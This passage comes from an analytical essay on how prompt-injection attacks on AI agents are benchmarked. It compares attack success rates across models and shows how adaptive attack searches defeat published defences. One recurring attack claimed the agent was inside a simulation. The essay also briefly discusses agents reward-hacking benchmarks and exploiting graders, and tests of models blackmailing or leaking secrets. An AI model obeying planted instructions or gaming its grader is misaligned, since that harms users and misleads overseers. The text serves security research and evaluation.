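Those percentages need careful reading because they count every failed attempt. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only once in 200 attempts, but at least one participant eventually beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, since a real attacker would know less about the conversation. But the concealment rule lowers the rates by excluding harmful actions that the agent disclosed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly double its official rate, and disclosure may matter little to a user whose files have already been deleted.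 Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. The judges did not score whether the agent finished the user's task, so the competition did not measure utility under attack.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the competition again in early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, and a larger contest offers prizes for attacks on agent software already in commercial use.

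### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic's results have improved fast. According to The Decoder, a technology news site citing the system card for Claude Opus 5, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test, though a test of that size would still have no successful attacks about 7 percent of the time if the true rate were 2 percent. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. OpenAI's 99.79 percent resistance figure for GPT-6 Astra means roughly one successful attack in 480 queries.

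Outside researchers report higher attack success rates, mainly because they restrict the attacker less. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections, unchanged, succeeded on 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks. When the attacker could revise each one until it worked, up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5 and at least 79 percent against the other five. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) had teams of AI agents write attacks together, and the strongest teams still succeeded against the most robust models it tested.

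| Model | Test | What the attacker may do | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser scenarios, via The Decoder | Anthropic's own attacks | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, via The Decoder | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AgentDojo, in *On Task, Off Track* | One attempt at an incorrect, near-target outcome | 3.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Huang and colleagues | Change the instruction or the page, learning between runs | 9.7% |
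| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Huang and colleagues | The same | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | Up to 64 attempts, revising each time | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | The same | 65.2% |

The rows show why a claim such as "this model resists 98 percent of attacks" needs to specify a threat model. They do not rank the models, since each test has its own tasks and definition of success.

*BrowseSafe++*, like *On Task, Off Track*, finds that attacks seeking a false answer still work more often than attacks seeking a harmful action. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41 percent of tasks where the attacker only wanted a false answer, but in 8 percent of those where the attacker wanted it to change something in an application. Recent models seem to have become better at refusing suspicious actions than at detecting wrong answers planted by an attacker. Wrong answers are the main danger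 for an agent that compares prices or writes research reports.

### Do capability scores predict resistance?

If better agents also resisted attacks better, a capability score would tell us something about security, and leaving out the attacker would matter less. The competition data offer only weak support for this. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so the more knowledgeable models resisted slightly better, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. The larger 2025 competition also found only a limited link between capability and resistance to attack.

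*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), a validity audit, re-ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured general knowledge with GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Models with more knowledge tended to have higher task success on τ²-bench, with a rank correlation of +0.60. After adjustment for knowledge, task success had a correlation of only +0.16 with resistance to the planted instructions in InjecAgent. The plausible range for that figure is −0.28 to +0.62, so the audit detected no further link, but Wang, Han and colleagues acknowledge that it could easily have missed a moderate one.

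Their main table allows a more direct comparison. Across its 18 models, the rank correlation between GPQA score and resistance on InjecAgent is about +0.29, which is close in strength to the competition's figure and points the same way. Individual models can fall far from the trend. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.3-70B both score about 50 percent on GPQA, but planted instructions succeeded 6 percent of the time against GPT-4.1-nano and 69 percent against Llama.

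The word "safety" is also too broad for what these benchmarks measure. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and second to last on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well through incompetence. On another test, which measures whether models blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, the audit found that more knowledgeable models tended to be less safe, but the link weakened when the team added more models.

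These correlations understate the case that more capable models resist attacks better. Korgul and colleagues tested six models on 18 everyday tasks, using clones of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. GPT-5 completed the most tasks when not under attack, 89 percent, and clicked on the fewest planted buttons and links, 13 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the second-highest completion rate, 83 percent, and attacks on it succeeded 20 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 completed 67 percent of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 43 percent of the time. In the late-2025 competition, the larger Claude models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones. Andy Zou of Gray Swan, whose business depends on finding weaknesses, ended a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), by saying that some recent models were making "incredible progress".

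Llama 4 Maverick complicates this in the Korgul study. It completed only 22 percent of the tasks, yet just 17 percent of the attacks on it succeeded, the second-lowest rate. The correlation between task completion and attack success is almost exactly zero across all six models, but about −0.7 without Llama 4 Maverick. A plausible explanation is that the weakest agents appear resistant because they can't reliably follow anyone's instructions, while the strongest can distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's. A straight-line correlation would miss that pattern, and six models are too few to establish it.

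Training is probably the bigger complication. Developers have been training models to resist injections while also making them more capable, so the newest models tend to be better at both without one causing the other. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. Anthropic's own results are also uneven. Mythos 5 got a record score on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

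Capability also helps attackers. The agent-swarm study found that highly capable models were particularly good at working together on attacks. In the airline tests, Qwen2.5-70B was both one of the best attackers and the easiest agent to fool. A capability score may give some indication of how a model will fare against a fixed attack, but it can't be used to predict whether the shopper or the seller will have the better model next year.

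### One hundred hostile pages

Even a low success rate can matter to an agent that reads a great deal. If each hostile page succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Ten pages would give just under 10 percent, and 300 would give 95 percent. Here n includes only hostile pages, so an agent that meets one in every thousand pages would have to read about 100,000 pages to reach 63 percent.

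Assuming independence is convenient but often wrong. Suppose nine agents in ten are immune to a certain attack and the tenth falls for it one time in ten. The average is still 1 percent per page, but after 100 hostile pages only about 10 percent of the agents have failed, instead of the 63 percent expected under independence. For a given average, such differences between agents always lower the chance that an attack succeeds at least once.

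Measured success rates often climb more slowly than the formula predicts, probably for this reason. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 99.9 percent by the 36th.

An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In *BrowseSafe++*, the unchanged injections worked on 0.49 percent of tasks against GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 27 percent of tasks, but the revised attacks succeeded on 65 percent. Against Sonnet 5, the unchanged injections worked on 2.05 percent of tasks and the revised attacks on 31 percent, well below the 73 percent expected from the same calculation. Revision evidently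 helped a lot against GPT-5.5, while Sonnet 5 seems to have resisted everything the attacker tried on many tasks.

Attacks can also build on one another. *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of long attacks, found that gradual steering over many steps often succeeds against agents that resist a single blunt instruction. A malicious page that fails on its own may still leave something in the agent's memory that helps the next one succeed.

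Different models tend to share weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker beat all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, or 28 percent, although it worked on each agent separately. If the agents had failed independently at their measured rates, the share would have been 13 percent at most. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. They also found 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation, that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. For a single shopper, shared weaknesses make it less likely that at least one page in a hundred will fool the agent. They are a greater risk for a company that runs thousands of copies of one agent, because a passage that fools one copy may fool most of the others on the same day.

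## Which features of benchmark design push the adversary out?

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually models the world as a Markov decision process. In this model, a fixed rule gives the probability of each next state, based on the current state and the agent's action. The rule can be complicated and random, but it never changes to exploit the agent's weaknesses. The behavior of anyone else, such as a shopkeeper, is part of the rule. In 1994 Michael Littman proposed using the Markov game for situations where treating others this way is unrealistic. In his two-player version, the next state depends on an opponent's action as well as the agent's, and whatever one side gains the other loses.

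Agent benchmarks generally resemble a Markov decision process. A hostile page can fit this model if the attack is static, meaning that researchers fix it in advance and run it unchanged against every agent. An adaptive attack is closer to a Markov game, because the attacker revises the page in response to a particular agent and its defences.

### Two scores, and why weak attacks flatter

As before, s(x, W) is the score an agent earns on task x in test world W, and C(W) is the set of worlds that an attacker could turn W into. Let Wₓ be the untampered world for task x, and let E stand for the average over the tasks that users might set. The benign score is

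B = E[ s(x, Wₓ) ]

and the adversarial score is

A = E[ min s(x, W′) ], with the minimum over all W′ in C(Wₓ)

A depends on the worst page the attacker could write for each task. There are far too many possible pages to test them all, so researchers try some and report the lowest score they find. An untested page might produce a lower score, so apart from random variation between runs, any error from a weak search overstates the system's performance.

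For example, suppose the phone seller could write 1,000 different descriptions, 20 of which would fool the agent. A tester who tries ten at random has an 82 percent chance of missing all 20 and declaring the agent safe. With 100 tries the chance falls to 12 percent.

The formula for A also assumes that the attacker can write a different page for each task. A real seller does not see the shopper's request, so one description has to work on everyone. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of attacker, who scores a planted text by how many user requests it hijacks. In the formula, the minimum then goes outside the average, which can raise the score but not lower it. Two teams could therefore test the same agent on the same pages and correctly report different adversarial scores if they assumed different things about what the attacker knows.

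An attacker also chooses what to aim for. *On Task, Off Track* points out that testing ever better wordings for one goal reveals little about how a model handles attacks with other goals. The paper reports tests of Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections, on language tasks such as summarising documents. Within three attempts, attacks with a conventional fixed goal succeeded on 3.2 percent of samples, while attacks that aimed for a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded on 36.7 percent.

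### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, shows how much a weak search can hide. The team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting: Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds optimised wording to the prompt.
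- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the text. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and looks for tool calls that occur both times.

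Eight of the 12 were tested on AgentDojo's agent tasks. The others were tested on jailbreaks or simpler injection tests without tools. For the agent tasks, the team used an automated search. One language model writes an injection, the defended agent runs with it, and another model rates how close the injection came to working. The first model uses that feedback to write the next version, for up to 800 runs per scenario. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard static attack for two of the four models.

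| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

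The GPT-5 Mini columns are more instructive. The static attack never worked on that model, with or without a defence, so a static test would give every row a perfect score. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 47 percent of the time, and its success rate varied widely between defences.

Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without details of the defence. When the team provided those details, the search learned to write injections that behave differently in MELON's second run, and success rose to 95 percent.

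The team also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. That comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding on 75 percent, and two did worse.

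These 2025 results are for models that developers have since replaced, and the team left out an important kind of defence, "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL. In these systems, the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios, though they can handle only some tasks. The paper shows that a low success rate for static attacks is poor evidence that a defence works, and that a convincing test needs an attacker with a budget and some information about the target. Because of the omission and the older models, it doesn't show that every defence fails.

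### Reproducible sandboxes

Benchmark designers have practical reasons to leave out adversaries. The way benchmarks work suggests what these reasons are, though the designers' own accounts would be better evidence.

A sandbox is a closed test environment that gives every agent the same pages, files and starting conditions, so that differences in score come from the agents. An adaptive attacker spoils this comparison because each agent ends up reading different text, so benchmark designers have a reason to leave the attacker out.

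Sandboxes don't rule out attackers, however. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and classed 34 as sandboxed. A sandbox is also a good place to run attacks that would harm real people elsewhere. Designers who want both an adaptive attacker and a fair comparison can fix the attacker's method and number of attempts instead of the wording of its attacks.

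Attack results may still be harder to reproduce. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of AI tests. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 68.8 percent of tasks in this version, close to the original 69.1 percent. But the "important instructions" attack succeeded 31.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent originally. The gap might be because the new version runs the agent with its own software, or because it uses a single version of the tasks. The problem does not affect every model, since the two attack rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close, at 8.5 and 7.3 percent.

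### Automatic grading

Capability benchmarks need tasks that software can grade, and an attacker adds a second outcome to check. When the attacker wants the agent to do something, a good solution is to have software check the simulated environment, as AgentDojo does. The same attack might fool a language model used as the judge. Shahriar and colleagues describe this weakness in OS-Harm, where injections can fool the AI judge that is supposed to grade them.

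An attack that aims for a false answer is harder to grade, because the answer can be wrong in many ways. *On Task, Off Track* had to combine AI checks with human validation to confirm that its targets were incorrect or harmful. Even grading by code can be wrong. In the contest for human attackers, human judges settled appeals against AgentDojo's automatic verdicts.

A search for attacks also tends to exploit the rule that scores it. *The Attacker Moves Second* used reinforcement learning against StruQ, and the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The team ended up checking all its successful attacks by hand, which is impractical for a benchmark that hundreds of groups want to run.

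The need for automatic grading may also make the user's tasks unrealistically safe. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some requests specify the action and every detail, some name the action but leave the details to a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. Precise requests are the easiest to grade, but Ma and colleagues argue that people usually delegate at least some of the details. A benchmark of precise requests could therefore understate the danger even if it includes an attacker.

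### A single leaderboard number

A leaderboard ranks agents by one number, and the benign completion rate is a natural choice. Adding an attacker introduces two more metrics, utility under attack and attack success rate, and these can favour different agents.

Security researchers often simplify in the opposite way, by leaving out how well the agent does its tasks. Of the 86 papers on threats that Shahriar and colleagues analysed, 66 gave attack success or a similar score as their main result, and only 19 of those also reported how many tasks the agent completed under the same attack. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks measured safety alone. An agent that refuses every task would score very well on many such tests.

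One remedy is to build security into the definition of success. ST-WebAgentBench, which has 375 web tasks, counts a task as complete only if the agent also followed the applicable policies. According to Li and colleagues, the average score under this rule is less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate. A benchmark with an attacker could similarly require the user's task to succeed and the attacker's to fail. That would give one number, though an agent that never finishes anything and one that obeys every attacker would both score zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* instead proposes twelve metrics, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Those would be more useful to a buyer, but they don't give a single ranking of agents.

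Even when a study reports a single rate, the choice of unit can change how models compare. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when counting attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when counting scenarios in which someone successfully attacked it.

### Cost per run

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that pairing them with the attacker's tasks gives 949 combinations. Even a static attack therefore takes nearly ten times as many runs as the benign test, and an adaptive attack multiplies this again. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* covered 80 scenarios with up to 800 runs each, or up to 64,000 runs for one model with one defence. The models that wrote and rated the injections required additional compute.

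The actual cost was much lower, since most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 runs. Among searches that succeeded, the median number of runs to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. A large company can afford that many runs, but they are a serious expense for a university group, particularly if each run takes an agent through dozens of web pages. Such a group would also have trouble budgeting, since Shahriar and colleagues found only 14 threat papers that reported how much time or how many tokens an attack took.

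Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to reduce the resources needed for adaptive testing. It keeps a ranked list of injections and their results. In each round, a language model uses the list to guess what kind of defence is in place and writes one new injection. It has no access to the agent's internals and stops after a few rounds. The team tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the static attack's success rate close to zero, but AutoDojo got past all of them except Progent. It raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28 percent.

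Cheap attacks probably miss many weaknesses. The more expensive search, which had more attempts and could see the filter's confidence scores, succeeded against PIGuard 71 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 percent with GPT-5 Mini. The models and tasks differ too, so the gap doesn't measure how much AutoDojo misses by spending less. Still, a small adaptive test is clearly better than a static one, and a capability team could limit the expense further by attacking only a sample of its tasks.

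### Attacks that go stale

A published attack becomes less effective once developers can train their models or filters against it. If a benchmark keeps using that attack, its security score will eventually be close to its benign score.

NIST describes an early example from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks far better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on others, and their success rate was dramatically higher. According to the Inspect Evals page, its version of AgentDojo leaves out better attacks from the two institutes' joint work because they are not public. Keeping attacks private helps them stay effective longer, but it prevents other researchers from checking the results.

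Tests can stay in use long after they are outdated. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* reports that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. It recommends treating a benchmark like a consumer price index, updating the basket of tasks as the world changes while keeping a stable set for comparisons over time. AutoDojo partly solves this problem for attacks, because researchers can add a newly published technique to the search without rebuilding the benchmark.

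Capability tasks also become outdated as their answers leak into training data, but attacks are harder to maintain because someone has to keep inventing ones that work on the latest models. This seems to be the practical obstacle with the least satisfactory remedy. A research team can build a sandbox or a grader once, but a benchmark with a useful attacker needs upkeep for as long as people rely on it.

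### Why security scores resist ranking

A capability team that accepted these drawbacks would still have to choose a security benchmark, and which model looks safest may depend on that choice. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. AgentHarm covers harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover injected instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target.

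They measured agreement with Kendall's W. For m benchmarks that each rank n models, without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the benchmarks and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. For four random rankings, W would average 0.25. Li and colleagues got 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the eleven models with complete results and concluded that there was no evidence of agreement.

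That result calls for considerable caution. Only two of the benchmarks measure resistance to injection, and ten of the eleven models tied at zero on one of them, InjecAgent. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that refuses harmful requests to also be good at ignoring planted text. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether two tests of the same kind of attack would agree.

The AgentDojo results also look odd. Attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and least often against Grok 4.20, which did worst on each of the other three benchmarks among the eleven models with complete results. By contrast, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that indirect attacks succeeded 9.5 to 12.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.6 and 58 to 59 percent against GPT-5.4. DTap used different attacks from AgentDojo, but the gap for Opus is still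 very large.

The 100 percent figures may result from a reversed AgentDojo scale. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the "security" score, and their tests included the Workspace Plus tasks, which the US AI Safety Institute added to the version in Inspect Evals. The page for that version describes security as the agent avoiding the attacker's goal but then, in brackets, as the attack success rate, which is the opposite. Li and colleagues argue that the figures are real because results were consistent across AgentDojo's settings, but a reversed scale would produce equally consistent results.

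Nobody has confirmed the error, but it would change the conclusion. Recalculating W from the paper's rounded figures, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19 for the published results. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which would be statistically significant agreement (p ≈ 0.01). Until someone checks the original runs, the reported lack of agreement is weak evidence that security rankings are arbitrary.

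There is better evidence that individual scores depend on details of the test. *On Task, Off Track* ranked models differently depending on whether its attacks aimed for incorrect or harmful outcomes. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) changed how three benchmarks described their tools but kept the harmful action and the scoring the same. In Agent Security Bench, replacing threatening tool names with neutral ones, such as "DNSPoisoning" with "DNSConfiguration", raised attack success by 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding threatening names in another benchmark, MCPTox, lowered attack success by 11 and 4 points, respectively.

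Benign scores can also be unstable. On AgentDojo, Karamchandani and colleagues found that threatening wording barely changed attack success with GPT-4o-mini, but it reduced benign completion by 5 points on tasks that needed the renamed tool. Capability researchers already accept some instability of this kind, so it isn't a sufficient reason to leave out attacks.

Capability researchers have a set of tests that everyone uses, which security researchers largely lack. Across the 86 threat papers, Shahriar and colleagues counted 124 benchmarks or datasets, some of them general datasets rather than security benchmarks. Of the 124, 93 appeared in only one paper. Only four of the other 31 were built specifically for agent security: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and BrowserART.

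Papers also use the same name for different measurements. In WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, attacks diverted the agent in up to 85.7 percent of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in 16.7 percent. Another paper could report either figure as "the attack success rate". A capability team that adds a security test may therefore do thousands of extra runs and get a number that readers cannot compare with other results.

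### Agents that exploit the grader

Many benchmark designers also assume the agent won't attack the test itself. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 audit tool, is used to check whether a task requires the ability it claims to measure, whether passing means the agent succeeded, and whether the benchmark's developers report their methods properly. Karamchandani and colleagues note that the checklist's creators found flaws that could seriously bias measurements of agent performance. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Daniel Kang says agents are "incredibly good at reward hacking benchmarks", which means getting a high score without doing the intended work.

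*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* describes a later audit in which agents could exploit every task in some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Some of those agents were told to look for ways to cheat, so the audit doesn't measure how often ordinary scores are wrong. The paper recommends keeping the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach, planting hidden values that no honest agent would find, and spending perhaps $10,000 on a deliberate attempt to cheat before trusting the results. Designers who add a hostile seller would also need these protections, because an agent that can read the answer key will find the cheapest phone regardless of what the seller writes.

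## Do publication incentives explain the omission?

A team with little time or money could still attack its agent on a small sample of tasks, so practical obstacles don't fully explain why capability papers leave the attacker out. Researchers may also have little to gain from the extra test. The argument from incentives has three steps:

1. Reviewers, the researchers who advise a conference on which papers to accept, favour papers with higher scores on benchmarks they know.
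2. An attack test takes time and money, and it can only lower the headline score.
3. An interesting attack on the same agent can go into another paper.

Even an honest researcher who wants more accepted papers would therefore report only the benign score and save any attack for a later paper.

### What reviewers reward

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied which qualities authors present as desirable in 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality praised. Two people annotated 40 of the papers and agreed 87 percent of the time, though their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

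Performance came up in 96 of the 100 papers, generalisation in 89 and novelty in 77. Only two mentioned possible negative effects of the work, and one of those did not discuss them. Performance consistently meant average correctness, with each case counting equally. Capability benchmarks usually score agents similarly, which hides the worst case.

These results are dated, since the newest papers in the sample predate today's language-model agents. They are also only indirect evidence about attackers. Birhane and colleagues used "negative effects" to mean harm that the research might do to people, for example through surveillance, not attacks on the system itself. They also did not analyze the papers' results sections, where an attack test would most likely appear.

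The study can't show what reviewers want either, because it has no rejected papers to compare with the accepted ones. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to win reviewers' approval, so papers reflect what authors think reviewers value. That may be enough for the incentive argument, since a researcher who expects reviewers to dislike an attack section has a reason to leave it out, even if that expectation is wrong. Birhane and colleagues also say that some reviewers see a state-of-the-art result (a better score than any earlier system's) as noteworthy or even necessary, but they draw this from earlier work, not from the 100 papers.

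Even within the sample, we cannot tell whether a focus on performance leads authors to neglect harm. Only four papers did not stress performance and only two mentioned negative effects, so there is almost no variation to compare.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten research values. In AI subfields such as computer vision, abstracts stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as in the earlier study. Because Jiang and colleagues used a different list of values and read only abstracts, their study doesn't replicate the earlier one. Their list groups privacy with fairness and ethics but omits security, so the study can't show whether authors now pay more attention to attackers than they used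 to.

Acceptance decisions are more direct evidence, and the conference ICLR publishes both its reviews and its decisions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Papers with the same average reviewer score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers that scored about 5 out of 10 in 2026, the median difference in acceptance rate between two topics was 6 percentage points.

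ICLR does not seem to have favored papers on language-model agents. In 2026 it accepted 26.1 percent of them, compared with 28.5 percent of all papers. With only 318 agent papers, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues did not examine whether reviewers favour benchmark records or attack tests. A study could compare acceptance rates for ICLR papers that report similar benchmark gains, some with an attack test and some without. Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because teams that add attack tests may be larger or more thorough, and reviewers might be responding to that.

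### Can an attack test only lower the score?

Publication incentives can explain the omission when a paper reports a single score. An attacker can always change nothing, so the adversarial score can't be higher than the benign score, apart from random variation between runs. The extra runs needed to test with an attacker are also a burden.

But authors can report scores both with and without attacks, and the score under attack may make their paper more attractive. Suppose a new agent completes 60 percent of tasks and its main rival completes 62 percent, so the new agent ranks lower on a leaderboard. If it still completes 50 percent under attack while the rival drops to 30 percent, its developers have a result worth publishing and a good reason to run the test. So the incentive argument predicts selective reporting, in which teams mention attacks when their own agent does well, rather than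 general omission.

AI companies also compete on benchmark scores, so their behaviour is a rough check on the incentive explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompt-injection results, which they would have a strong reason to withhold if such results could only hurt them. Anthropic has also presented its models' resistance as an achievement. But the AI Agent Index found no published internal safety results for most of its agents. Selective reporting would explain this, but so would a difference in resources, since the largest developers can afford security teams and smaller ones may not have run the tests.

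### Attacks as separate papers

Researchers can publish attacks as standalone papers. Birhane and colleagues quote examples of novelty claims from their sample of 100 highly cited papers. One is a claim to the first attack algorithm for a particular threat model, so at least one paper in the sample was about an attack.

Such papers have become much more common since then. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, 422 were mainly about red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and 127 were about adversarial robustness. Together these make up a quarter of the safety papers but less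 than 1 percent of all the papers.

A paper about attacks can get into a leading conference without a capability result, but this doesn't show that capability teams hold back their attacks to publish twice. WebArena's creators did not gain a second paper when hostile reviews appeared in its shop, because a different group had written them. Comparing the author lists of capability benchmarks with those of later attacks on them would show how typical this case is.

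### What the growth in safety papers measures

A similar count, covering only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found that safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The years differ from those in the ten-conference count, and the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. The choice of conferences matters too, though the ten-conference count's 2025 figure is 6.4 percent with or without the three ethics conferences.

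A second round of checking probably matters more. Silva and Oduro had a model reread every candidate paper and dropped those in which safety was only a side issue. This lowered the safety share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points, so without it their 2025 figure would have been around 8 percent. The three-conference count appears to have kept every paper its model classed as safety.

The definition of safety also affects the totals. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and classed the robustness of narrow models, such as image classifiers, as reliability. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had used a broader definition, and Silva and Oduro's first screening classed only 27 percent of 1,882 papers from their safety set as safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a very broad definition and a much larger collection of articles,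 not limited to top conferences, and estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research from 2018 to 2023.

None of these counts can show whether capability papers have changed. Both conference counts assign each paper to one class according to its main focus. At a conference with 1,000 papers, 64 of them on safety, the safety share would stay at 6.4 percent even if half of the other 936 added a short attack test. If such a test had caused a capability paper to be included in the safety count, Silva and Oduro's second reading would remove it, since safety would be a side issue. If a team made the attack as important as the capability result, the paper could be counted as safety research and no longer as capability research.

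The number of papers that leave out attackers could also have risen sharply even as the share of safety papers grew. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. The number outside the safety class rose by almost 12,000, although some of those papers are about ethics or reliability. The count also excludes the conferences' separate datasets and benchmarks tracks, a natural place to publish an agent benchmark.

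Counts of companies' research have a similar problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, used a language model to classify 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind by title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. According to the post, the lists are not directly comparable, because Google DeepMind's is an index of papers and the other two are company blogs. Classifying by title can also miss attack tests. An announcement of a better coding agent would probably count as capability research even if it reported results under attack, so Anthropic's falling share doesn't mean that it tests its systems against attackers less.

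### Separate communities

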